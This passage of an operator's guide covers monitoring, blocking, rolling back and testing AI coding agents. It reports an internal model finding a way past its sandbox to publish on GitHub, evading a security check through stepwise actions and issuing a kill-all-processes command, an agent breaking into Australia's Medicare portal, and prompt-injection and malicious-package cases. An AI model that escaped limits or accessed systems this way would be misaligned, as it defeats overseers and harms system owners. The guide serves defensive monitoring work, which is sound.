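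To predict how well an approver will work, an operator should therefore look at the agent's tasks. An agent that edits code in its own repository will rarely have to choose between similar objects with different owners, but one that manages a shared cluster will do so constantly. Anthropic's 17% would be a poor estimate for the cluster agent.

### Which decisions to leave to a person

According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the harness in auto mode applies the operator's own rules before the approver judges an action, and a rule can forbid the action or require the harness to ask the user. The operator could require this for every action that can't be undone, such as publishing a package or deleting a cloud resource, and leave the rest to the approver.

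Fewer approval prompts should reduce fatigue, but testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The content of the prompt probably matters too, because a person who sees only `npm test` has nothing to judge it by. A more useful prompt would show the user's original request, the exact objects that would change and who owns them, and any outside text the agent had read. The tool-call log already contains much of this.

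None of these studies tested such a prompt. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This is encouraging because it suggests that users read the plans, though they may reject them because they dislike the design rather than because the plans are unsafe.

### Reviewing whole trajectories

A monitor can also assess what a whole series of actions is meant to achieve. OpenAI does this for the coding agents that its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each conversation after it ends. The monitor looks for actions that conflict with the user's intent or with company rules, and assigns a category and a severity. It finishes within 30 minutes of the end of the conversation, and people then investigate the suspicious cases.

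This monitor reads everything that auto mode's approver doesn't, including tool results and the agent's reasoning, so it can check where a job number came from or notice that the agent planned to get around a restriction. The drawback is that it also reads any injected text and any excuses the agent makes.

In its first five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 produced moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own staff testing the system. That is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate. No real conversation produced an alert of the highest severity.

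These counts don't show how much the monitor missed. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees tend to report what is easy to notice. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work. Less than 0.1% of the agents' activity was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local setups. Across tens of millions of trajectories, that could still be more than 10,000, and an unusual setup may be riskier than a standard one.

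A review half an hour after the work ends is too late to stop a stolen key from leaving the machine, but it can still be early enough to prevent later harm. In the Cline case, the unauthorized release came weeks after the injected issue.

### When acceptable steps add up to a bad outcome

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company later added a monitor that runs during the session. Its staff had been using an internal model that could work on a problem for a very long time. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

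In one case, a user told the model to post its results only to the chat service Slack, but the project's instructions said to submit results as a public proposal on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a way past the sandbox's limits and published the results on GitHub. The effect resembled an injection because text in the project overrode the user's request, although nobody had planted that text to mislead an agent.

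In a second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it got past the check through steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to consider both whether each action is allowed and what outcome the sequence is leading to. Auto mode's approver reads earlier tool calls, so it could notice some of these sequences, but its task is to decide whether the next call may run.

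OpenAI suspended access to the model while it built new tests and safeguards. The new monitor checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, though OpenAI gives no numbers. It judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity, which seems generous for some of them. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the following weeks. The monitor at first interrupted legitimate work too often,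 and OpenAI is still adjusting it.

A monitor that rereads the whole trajectory after every call also processes about 50 times as much text over 100 calls as one that reviews it once at the end. Reviewing after every tenth call cuts this to between five and six times as much, but could let up to nine more calls run after the one that should have raised an alarm. An operator could add a review after any blocked action, since the first warning in OpenAI's second case was a blocked attempt.

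## Stopping, undoing and investigating an action

When a rule, a model or a person finds something wrong with an action, the monitor can respond in eight main ways. From roughly the least disruptive to the most, it can:

1. Log the action and let it run. A false alarm costs only storage.
2. Alert someone while the action runs. A false alarm costs a few minutes of that person's attention.
3. Ask the user before the action runs. The agent has to wait, and each extra question adds to approval fatigue.
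4. Refuse the action and give the agent a reason. An agent doing honest work may find another way or may fail at its task.
5. Hold the action until a check is complete. Other work can continue, except for anything that needs the result.
6. Undo the action afterwards. This can also erase useful work that the agent has done since.
7. Stop the session and its whole process tree. The task fails, and a job that stops halfway can leave data in an inconsistent state.
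8. Revoke the credentials the agent could reach. Every other program that uses them stops working too.

The right response depends on whether the effect stays on the machine and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Response | Reversible local effect, such as an edit to a tracked file | Irreversible local effect, such as deleting a file that has no backup | External effect, such as an upload or a published package |
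|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Usually enough | Shows what is gone | Shows what left and where it went |
| Alert | Enough if someone checks before using the result | Too late for the file | Too late for a small upload, but limits later harm |
| Ask | Rarely worth the interruption | Suitable | Suitable, if the question names the destination |
| Refuse | Suitable for protected files, such as agent settings | Suitable if the task doesn't require it | Suitable if the operator hasn't approved the destination |
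| Hold | Rarely needed | Suitable | Suitable if the agent doesn't need a reply |
| Undo | Suitable | Impossible | Usually impossible |
| Stop the session | Useful if the agent keeps repeating the edit | Saves whatever remains | Interrupts a long transfer |
| Revoke credentials | No effect | No effect | Necessary if a secret may have left |

*POLAR* (2026) cites a definition from automated planning in which an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the original state. Whether such a sequence exists often depends on preparation. For example, if the harness copies a file before deleting it, the deletion belongs in the left column of the table instead of the middle one.

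Even with preparation, an operator can't reverse an upload, because the recipient keeps the data. When an action can't be reversed, the operator can only take a compensating action, which is a new action that reduces the harm, such as refunding a payment or deprecating a package, as Cline's maintainers did. *POLAR* describes two systems that automate recovery. SagaLLM writes compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions, which a separate agent can reverse. *POLAR* objects that nobody can audit the recovery in such systems until it has run. A compensating action is also a tool call with side effects, so the monitor should check it like any other tool call.

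### When the monitor fails

A monitor can crash, lose its connection or take too long to decide. It fails open if actions then proceed without a verdict, and it fails closed if they don't.

The company with 200 agents makes 100,000 tool calls a day, or about 3,100 every 15 minutes if they are spread evenly over eight hours. If the monitor is down for 15 minutes and fails open, those calls run unchecked. If it fails closed, all 200 agents stop, which loses 50 hours of agent work.

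Blocking an unchecked action is worth the cost when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of blocking it. If delaying a package release costs $50 and a malicious release would cost $500,000, the company should block whenever p is above one in 10,000. For an edit to a tracked file, the loss might be $20 of work to revert it and the cost of waiting $1, so blocking pays only if p is above 5%.

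The monitor should therefore fail closed for external and irreversible actions. It can fail open for reversible edits inside a sandbox, as long as the log still works. An operator shouldn't estimate p from normal operation, though, because an attacker may be able to cause the outage.

A timeout is also a missing verdict, so the same rule applies. The message to the agent should state that the check did not finish, so that the agent can wait and retry instead of looking for a way around a rule that doesn't exist. Killing a command that is already running can do harm, for instance by leaving a database half converted to a new format. Running the command on a disposable copy of the data avoids this.

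### Cordon: a task as one transaction

Databases have long grouped related changes into transactions, so that either all of the changes take effect or none do. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a whole agent task. It holds the effects of every tool call until the task ends, whereas Tether's disposable layer holds the effects of a single command.

In their main example, an agent has to diagnose a service failure. It reads application logs that contain an access key, summarizes them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the staff on duty. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Cordon handles the task as follows:

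1. It opens a transaction and attaches every tool call to it. It rejects a call that can't describe its effects, or records that the call is outside its control.
2. It gives each result an identifier and records which later results, files and messages derive from it. The summary derives from the logs, and the message derives from the summary.
3. It applies file changes to a private copy of the project, called shadow state. The agent can read its own changes there, but they don't yet exist in the real project.
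4. It places the Slack message in an outbox without sending it.
5. It validates the task as a whole. Here it finds a path from a secret to an outgoing message and checks whether the agent has authority to send such data to Slack.
6. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real project and sends the message. If not, it discards both. When one action needs a person's approval, Cordon holds only that action.

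Chen and colleagues write the rule for the last step as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Cordon lets a task take effect only if it fits the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. The task's external effects must also still be in the outbox, and Cordon must be able to reverse the task's writes and deletions. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule, with compensating actions for effects that the system can't roll back.

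If Cordon crashes before a command has started, it cancels the task. If it crashes partway through a command, a person has to review the command, because Cordon can't determine how much of it ran. After a crash, Cordon resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. This avoids duplicate payments, but a payment could be lost.

### What Cordon cannot hold back

An outbox can hold messages that need no answer until the task ends, but an agent can't continue its research if its web searches are held there too. Cordon blocks network access for commands by default. When a tool needs network access, a proxy allows connections to listed servers and records them. Those requests, and any data hidden in them, apparently leave before the final validation.

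Cordon also can't reverse a message after releasing it, or control plugins whose effects it doesn't observe. To save time, its snapshots exclude folders such as `.git` and `node_modules`. Git hooks and installed packages are usually in these folders, so an operator should check what happens to changes there before relying on Cordon to undo them.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows of their own, one for each pairing of nine types of existing defence with five kinds of risk. The risks included a command that quietly changed an SSH configuration file and a cleanup that deleted far too many files. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in every workflow. The researchers also wrote an imitation of each defence and tested it on its five workflows. Cordon stopped all 45 harmful actions, while the imitations together stopped 14, detected five too late and missed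 26.

This is good evidence that Cordon stops the kinds of harm it was designed for, but weak evidence that it is better than any real product. The 14 is a total for nine imitations, and the five risks closely match Cordon's checks. The paper reports no false-positive rate, but on samples of two standard benchmarks the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90% against 87.5% on one, and 100% with and without it on the other), so Cordon did not obviously obstruct harmless work.

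The average workflow took 25.55 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.35 seconds when the test approved every flagged action and 23.64 seconds when it rejected them, because rejected tasks ended early. All 45 workflows contained something risky, so these times don't show how much Cordon would slow ordinary tasks.

In each of the rollback test's 15 trials, an agent made a bad change, the system being tested tried to reverse it, and a check tested whether work could continue. Cordon passed all 15 and took about 4 milliseconds to reverse each change. Git's `restore` and `reset` commands passed none because they left new files behind. Adding a cleanup command raised Git's score to 12, and the remaining failures came from changed file permissions. Undoing an agent's work with Git can therefore leave some changes in place, possibly including files that run later.

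### Seconds to send, minutes to review

A response can prevent an effect only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time for the effect to happen.

Suppose an injected command uploads data at 20 megabits per second, or 2.5 MB per second. The table shows how much of each file the command will have uploaded if someone cuts the connection after five minutes.

| Data | Size | Time to upload | Sent after five minutes |
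|---|---|---|---|
| An SSH key | 3 KB | About a millisecond, once connected | All of it |
| A source code repository | 50 MB | 20 seconds | All of it |
| A customer database | 2 GB | 13 minutes | 750 MB |

An alert is therefore useful against slow theft of a large file, but it can't prevent the theft of a key. A whole task in the Cordon experiment took less than half a minute, and most people would not have opened an alert by then. OpenAI's 30-minute review of finished conversations could come too late even to protect the database.

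Holding the upload keeps the transfer from starting until the decision is complete. A five-minute review then adds a five-minute delay but can still protect the key. Without a hold, even a fast response can only limit what the attacker does with the key, for instance by revoking it before anyone uses it.

### The Medicare portal

In a 2026 case in Australia, an agent working on a task from OpenAI took an unauthorized action on its own. The case involved delays of weeks. Nobody has reported a prompt injection.

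OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation in June. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released to parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. This happened late in the morning on June 18 in the United States, which was early on June 19 in Australia.

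OpenAI found the access in August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs that it had started after the Hugging Face incident in July. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to August 11. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts 84 days from access to notice. (That count uses the American date for the access and the Australian date for the email. Either country's dates alone give 83.)

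| Interval | Length | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Access to discovery | About 54 days | OpenAI had not yet reviewed the run |
| Discovery to email | About 30 days | OpenAI was checking the facts |
| Email to first reading | 35 hours | The message went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day |
| First reading to portal shutdown | Just over 4 days | A weekend passed, and staff then confirmed the flaw |

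The model obtained aggregate statistics and internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. But the portal stayed online with the same flaw for almost three months, and anyone else who found it could have used it. The government's systems also missed the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

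OpenAI said it spent the month before its email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking is reasonable, because a false report would waste the agency's time, but the month didn't produce an accurate report. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its September 28 statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that trusted the email would have had no reason to replace the credentials.

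Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the company had learned to report incidents even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in an unintended way. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said this monitoring let OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI had also changed its notification policy by then, so we can't credit the improvement to the alarm alone.

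OpenAI could find the June access in August only because it still had records of the run. It is now reviewing agent tests dating back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. In November, Infobae reported that the Australian government would make AI companies report such incidents immediately, though its announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

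### Investigating an incident

Services Australia confirmed the flaw before it took the portal offline. When isolating a system causes little disruption, an investigator should isolate it first and look for proof afterwards. The invented incident below illustrates this. It starts from the sample log record in which an agent working for a developer named Ana installs a package called `@example/login`. All times are UTC.

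| Time | Event | Source of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Ana asks the agent to get a project running | Tool-call log |
| 14:03:05 | The agent reads a documentation page | Tool-call log |
| 14:03:41 | Call `s-4127-038` installs `@example/login` | Tool-call log |
| 14:03:45 | The installation script opens the file that holds Ana's npm token | Kernel record |
| 14:03:46 | The script sends 2 KB to an unfamiliar server | Kernel record |
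| 14:03:52 | The script creates a job that will run every hour, on the hour | Kernel record |
| 14:04:20 | The monitor sends an alert | Monitor's log |
| 14:11:00 | Ben, the engineer on duty, opens the alert | Alert system |

By the time the alert went out, the token had probably been in the attacker's hands for 34 seconds. Ben can still limit the damage, and he works through six steps:

1. **Preserve the logs (14:12).** Ben suspends automatic deletion and copies the logs to a machine that the agent's credentials can't reach. He also saves the package and the documentation page.
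2. **Isolate the machine (14:14).** He disconnects Ana's laptop from the network and pauses the agent's processes. Killing them would destroy whatever they hold in memory. If data were still leaving, he would disconnect the laptop before copying anything.
3. **Rotate the credentials (14:19).** From another computer, he revokes the npm token and checks that npm rejects it. He then replaces every other secret that the script could have read, without waiting for proof that it did. The new ones stay off Ana's laptop, where the script could steal them again. The attacker had about 15 minutes to use the npm token, so Ben checks the registry for releases in that period and finds none.
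4. **Rebuild the chain (14:35).** He works backwards from the connection to the script, from the script to npm and the shell, and from the shell to call `s-4127-038`. Before that call, the agent had read AGENTS.md, README.md and the documentation page. Only the page mentions `@example/login`.
5. **Find other sessions (15:10).** He searches all the logs for the page's hash, the package name and the server's address. Two other agents had read the page. One installed nothing. The other installed the package at 11:20 on a Mac that belongs to a colleague, Chloe, and Ben isolates that machine and rotates its credentials too.
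6. **Check for persistence (from 14:50).** Ben disables the hourly job on Ana's laptop before its first run at 15:00. On both machines he checks startup files, login keys, Git hooks, agent settings and instruction files such as AGENTS.md.

The package name is strong evidence that the page led to the installation, but the model could also have produced the name by itself. Ben can test this by repeating the task on an isolated machine, several times with the page and several times without it. He should block the installation during these runs, because he only needs to see whether the agent requests the package. If it does so only when it has read the page, the page is almost certainly the source.

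The saved page contains an outdated package name that an attacker had claimed, as in Clerk's case, but no hidden instructions. So Ben writes to the site's owner and to npm that afternoon, before he knows how many other people installed the package.

Chloe's Mac is harder to restore. It had no kernel recorder, so the monitor raised no alarm at 11:20. The scheduler's log shows that the job ran every hour from 12:00 to 15:00, and each run could have downloaded different code. Ben can't reverse the changes as he can on Ana's laptop, because he has no list of them. He therefore keeps a copy of the disk as evidence, erases the Mac and reinstalls the operating system.

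## Testing whether the monitoring works

An attacker's package had been running on Chloe's Mac for hours before Ben discovered that the Mac had no kernel recorder. A simple test could have revealed this when she first started using an agent. An operator can test a monitor by performing harmless marked actions and checking for their records, replaying ordinary work and counting the false alarms, staging injections in an isolated copy, and running timed drills.

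### Marking actions at every layer

A marker is a random string that appears nowhere else, such as `mk-7f3a91`. The tester has an agent perform harmless actions that contain the marker, then searches every log for it.

| Harmless action | Where the marker should appear |
|---|---|
| Run a command with the marker as an argument | Tool-call log and process record |
| Create, rename and delete a file named after the marker | Kernel record |
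| Look up the marker as a subdomain of a domain the operator owns | Record of domain lookups |
| Upload the marker to the operator's own test server | Proxy log, with a matching connection in the kernel record |
| Try to open a decoy key file named after the marker | A refusal in the log, and an alert |
| Schedule a job that writes the marker to a file a minute later | Kernel record, linked to the agent's session |

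If the test server's own log shows that the marker arrived but the monitor has no record of the upload, the monitor missed it. The tester should also put some of these actions inside a small compiled program, so that the marker never appears in the tool call and only the system-level recorder can detect it.

The tester should repeat the whole set of tests on every operating system in use, and through connected tools and delegated agents. Recorders lose events when a machine is busy, so one run should open 1,000 marked files during a large package installation and count how many appear in the log. To test redaction, the tester should include a fake password in a command and then search the logs to confirm that it does not appear in readable form.

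Some decoys are worth leaving in place after the test. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that guidance from three US agencies recommends "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its intended boundaries. A fake access token makes a good canary because no legitimate task needs it.

### Replaying ordinary work

To measure false positives, the operator records a few weeks of ordinary sessions and runs the monitor on them. If the monitor reads only tool calls, a log of those calls is enough. If it relies on system calls, the operator has to run the commands again in a copy of the original environment, with simulated versions of any outside services. The sample should include legitimate work that looks suspicious, such as updating dependencies, changing a database's structure or building software from source.

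Recorded work can include harmful actions, and a tester who assumes it is all harmless will count correct blocks as false positives. A reviewer should therefore judge every blocked action, mixed with a random sample of allowed ones, without knowing which ones the monitor blocked.

Because replay can't show how an agent responds to a denial, the next step is a live trial with a few developers. The operator can compare how many tasks their agents finish, and how quickly, with blocking on and off.

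### Staging injections in an isolated copy

The isolated copy should have the same harness, model, settings, tools and rules as the real setup, but only fake credentials and network access only to the test server. Before the first run, the tester should use markers to confirm that nothing in the copy can reach a real service. The tester then plants text in every channel through which outsiders can reach the agent. The text requests a harmless marked action that stands in for a theft or a change of settings.

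NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which also recommends canaries, advises operators to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before deployment. It says to use AI attackers only where an action outside the test could not harm critical systems.

If the model resists every injection, the monitor has nothing to catch. This nearly happened in Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code. The tester should therefore also do runs in which a script replaces the model and sends the harness the tool calls that a hijacked agent would make, so that each of these runs tests the monitor. The runs with the real model show how often an attack succeeds against the whole system.

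An attacker who fails will try again, so the test should allow several rounds. Sistla and colleagues had a model attack Tether on ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds each. Each successful attack showed them a specific error that they could fix. The operator should keep successful attacks and rerun them after every update, but use new attacks to measure the next version. After a real incident, the operator can replay its trajectory to check whether the new controls would have stopped it, as the agencies also recommend.

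### Timing a drill

A drill starts with a marked upload at a time the staff on duty don't know in advance. The tester notes when the upload reached the test server, when the alert went out, when someone opened it and when that person stopped the agent. All the clocks must agree, or the intervals between these times will be wrong.

In the invented npm incident, the alert came 34 seconds after the upload, but Ben took nearly seven minutes to open it and three more to disconnect the laptop. A faster detector would have saved at most 34 seconds out of about ten minutes. Some drills should take place at night and on weekends, since the delay in shutting down the Medicare portal included a weekend. Drill reports should include the slowest response time as well as the median, because an attacker needs only one slow response.

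A second kind of drill tests whether the evidence is available. Amazon Web Services (2026) recommends simulating an incident, having analysts retrieve the records, and checking that logs are kept for at least the average time it takes to detect an incident. That standard is too low because some incidents take much longer than average to detect. OpenAI, for example, took about 54 days to find the Medicare access.

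The operator should also switch the monitor off during a drill. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering. If the agent can still publish a package to a test registry while the monitor is down, the monitor fails open, meaning that commands it should block can run unchecked.

### A test set that the rules have never met

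A rule will usually do well on the examples its author used to write it. This may have improved the results for both Tether and auto mode. Anthropic adjusted the approver's first stage on its set of 52 overeager actions and then reported the miss rate on the same set, so the rate on new actions may be higher.

An operator can build a fairer test set in five steps:

1. Set the test material aside before anyone writes a rule.
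2. Divide the material by project and type of attack. Calls from one session resemble each other, so a random division of calls would put near-copies on both sides.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the rules write the attacks. That person can work from the inventory of the agent's privileges.
4. Decide which actions count as harmful, and what counts as a catch, before running the monitor.
5. Give the rules' authors only the totals, and record every use of the set. Once they have seen individual failures, those cases belong with the development material.

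The operator will need new test sets regularly, because policies take many revisions. Sistla and colleagues note that it took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. Sessions recorded after the latest revision are a convenient source of harmless cases. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similar safeguard for models. In July 2026 it launched a testbed that evaluates them on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

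### How many alerts are real

Suppose the company with 100,000 tool calls a day has 10 harmful ones, and its monitor has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The monitor flags 9 of the harmful calls and about 400 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 409 alerts, or about 2%, are real.

If h is the share of calls that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

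hr / (hr + (1 − h)f).

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 400 | 2% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 10 | 400 | 2% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.04% | 9 | 40 | 18% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.004% | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Harmful calls rise to 100 a day | 90 | 400 | 18% |

When harmful calls are this rare, even perfect recall barely changes the share of alerts that flag harmful calls. If each alert takes five minutes to review, 409 alerts take 34 hours, which is more than four people can do in a working day. Reviewers would soon stop reading carefully, as users do with approval prompts.

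If the monitor blocks calls without alerting anyone, 400 false positives are less of a problem, because most only make the agent try one more time. The operator can block at a low threshold and alert a person only after repeated denials or an attempt to use a canary.

A benchmark can hide this problem because attacks are far more common in it than in ordinary work. In Tether's test, 344 of the 418 blocked trajectories (82%) were harmful. If one of a company's 1,000 daily sessions were harmful, the same error rates would produce one true alert and 47 false ones. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that most blocks in real use will be false alarms.

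### Rates per call and per trajectory

Anthropic's 0.4% false-block rate is per call, while Tether's 4.7% is per trajectory, so auto mode isn't necessarily more accurate than Tether. False blocks add up over a session, as exposures to injected text do. If calls are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 harmless calls at 0.4% is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%. Under the same assumption, a 4.7% rate over a 200-call trajectory corresponds to about 0.024% per call.

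False blocks often come in groups, however, because one badly written rule can block the same command repeatedly. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 200 calls has 0.8 false blocks on average. If they came in groups of eight, only about 10% of sessions would have any, although the rate per call would be the same.

When Sistla and colleagues tested auto mode on whole trajectories, it blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. Wrongly blocking 0.4% of calls would produce that result if trajectories had about 25 independent calls, or if they were longer and the mistakes were clustered. The tasks and the approver's model also differed from those in Anthropic's test. The fairest comparison is to run both monitors on the same trajectories.

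Recall also differs between single calls and whole trajectories. If a monitor catches each harmful call half the time and its errors are independent, it will catch at least one in 94% of trajectories with four harmful calls. But if the first call sends out a key, catching the fourth is too late. A test of prevention should therefore count a catch only if it comes before the harm.

### What small samples allow

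Auto mode missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. With 10 harmful calls a day, it would miss about one to three of them.

An attack may also have a nonzero success rate even if it never succeeds in testing. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit for p of roughly 3/n. If Trajectory Labs' 720 unsuccessful attempts were independent, the limit would be about 0.4%. Counting only the 72 distinct scenarios raises it to about 4%, and the real limit is probably in between.

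The same reasoning applies to Tether's 344 blocked attacks. If the attacks were independent, the miss rate could be as high as 0.9%. But they came from at most 85 different harmful side tasks, so the upper limit on the miss rate for a new kind of task is at least 3.5%.

An operator can use this formula to choose the size of a test. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's recall is above 90%, the operator needs it to catch all of 29 independent attacks. For recall above 99%, it has to catch all of 299. These sample sizes account only for chance, so a larger sample won't correct the error if the attacks in the test are easier than real ones.

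### What OWASP and NIST recommend

OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, announced a list of the ten main risks in agentic applications on December 9, 2025 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). The first entry, the hijacking of an agent's goal, includes indirect prompt injection. The list has no legal force unless a contract or a regulator adopts it.

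According to Graylog's *What is the OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI*, OWASP recommends addressing this risk with continuous logging, a baseline of normal behaviour with alerts for deviations, and regular tests that simulate a takeover of the agent's goal. Shah writes in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)* that OWASP's entries for other risks recommend logs that nobody can alter, behavioural monitoring and a way to shut an agent down.

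The guidance from NIST and its partners, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, is more detailed. The agencies published it on October 16, 2026, as ten voluntary practices, and National Law Review notes that it is expressly not legal or compliance guidance. (Its "super intelligence" is the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The agencies recommend that operators:

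- monitor the model, the harness, the machine and the network;
- keep agents away from the monitors and their logs;
- attack the monitors as a test, and treat text from the agent as a possible attack on them;
- keep timestamped, tamper-resistant logs that are sufficient to reconstruct each trajectory, and preserve refused tool calls when investigating an incident;
- check the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms before restarting an agent after an incident.

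The agencies wrote these practices mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. Their definition of an incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so it excludes actions caused by prompt injection. An operator who tests only for such incidents would therefore not test for injection, even though the same logs and controls are useful against it.

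Lawyers writing in National Law Review predict that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which gives operators a reason to keep their test results.

NIST's other work on agents is less advanced. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes an October 27, 2026 blog post that recommends keeping a tamper-evident record of an agent's actions that the agent can't change. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles, and plans a practice guide. It is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on October 20, 2026, still lists the overlays for single and multiple agents as proposals.

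Companies and researchers that responded to a NIST inquiry said continuous monitoring of agents is essential but immature, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). For now, operators must decide for themselves what counts as a passing result.

### Acceptance checklist

The operator should set the pass marks before testing begins. The evidence should come from testing the versions of the model, harness and rules that will be deployed, not from a vendor's description of a feature. If any of these versions changes, the operator should rerun at least the marker tests and the saved attacks.

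| Item | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Every layer records actions | Search results for each marker on each operating system, including refused actions and background jobs |
| The recorder keeps up with heavy work | Number of marked events sent and found during a large installation, and the recorder's count of dropped events |
| Effects lead back to their cause | A sample of file changes and connections that an analyst correctly traced to a tool call and a user request |
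| The agent can't alter the records | Failed attempts, from the agent's own account, to edit or delete logs and to disable the hook or recorder |
| Logs protect secrets and last long enough | A search that doesn't find the planted password, and a complete record retrieved from near the end of the retention period |
| Ordinary work can continue | False blocks per call and per trajectory, the length of the trajectories, and a reviewer's decision on each block |
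| The monitor catches harmful actions | Catches and misses for each type of attack, the number of distinct scenarios, confidence intervals, and whether each catch came before the harm |
| The test was independent | The date and source of each case, the authors of the attacks, and a record of every earlier use of the test set |
| Staff can handle the alerts | Expected true and false alerts per day at the real volume of calls, compared with the hours available for review |
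| People respond in time | Timestamps from unannounced drills, including nights and weekends, with the slowest result |
| The monitor fails safely | Records from a deliberate outage in which attempts to publish, send and delete did not go through |
| Credentials can be revoked | A test credential that the service rejected after revocation, and the time this took |
| Someone has accepted the remaining gaps | A signed list of the actions, machines and services that the monitor doesn't cover, with a person responsible for each |
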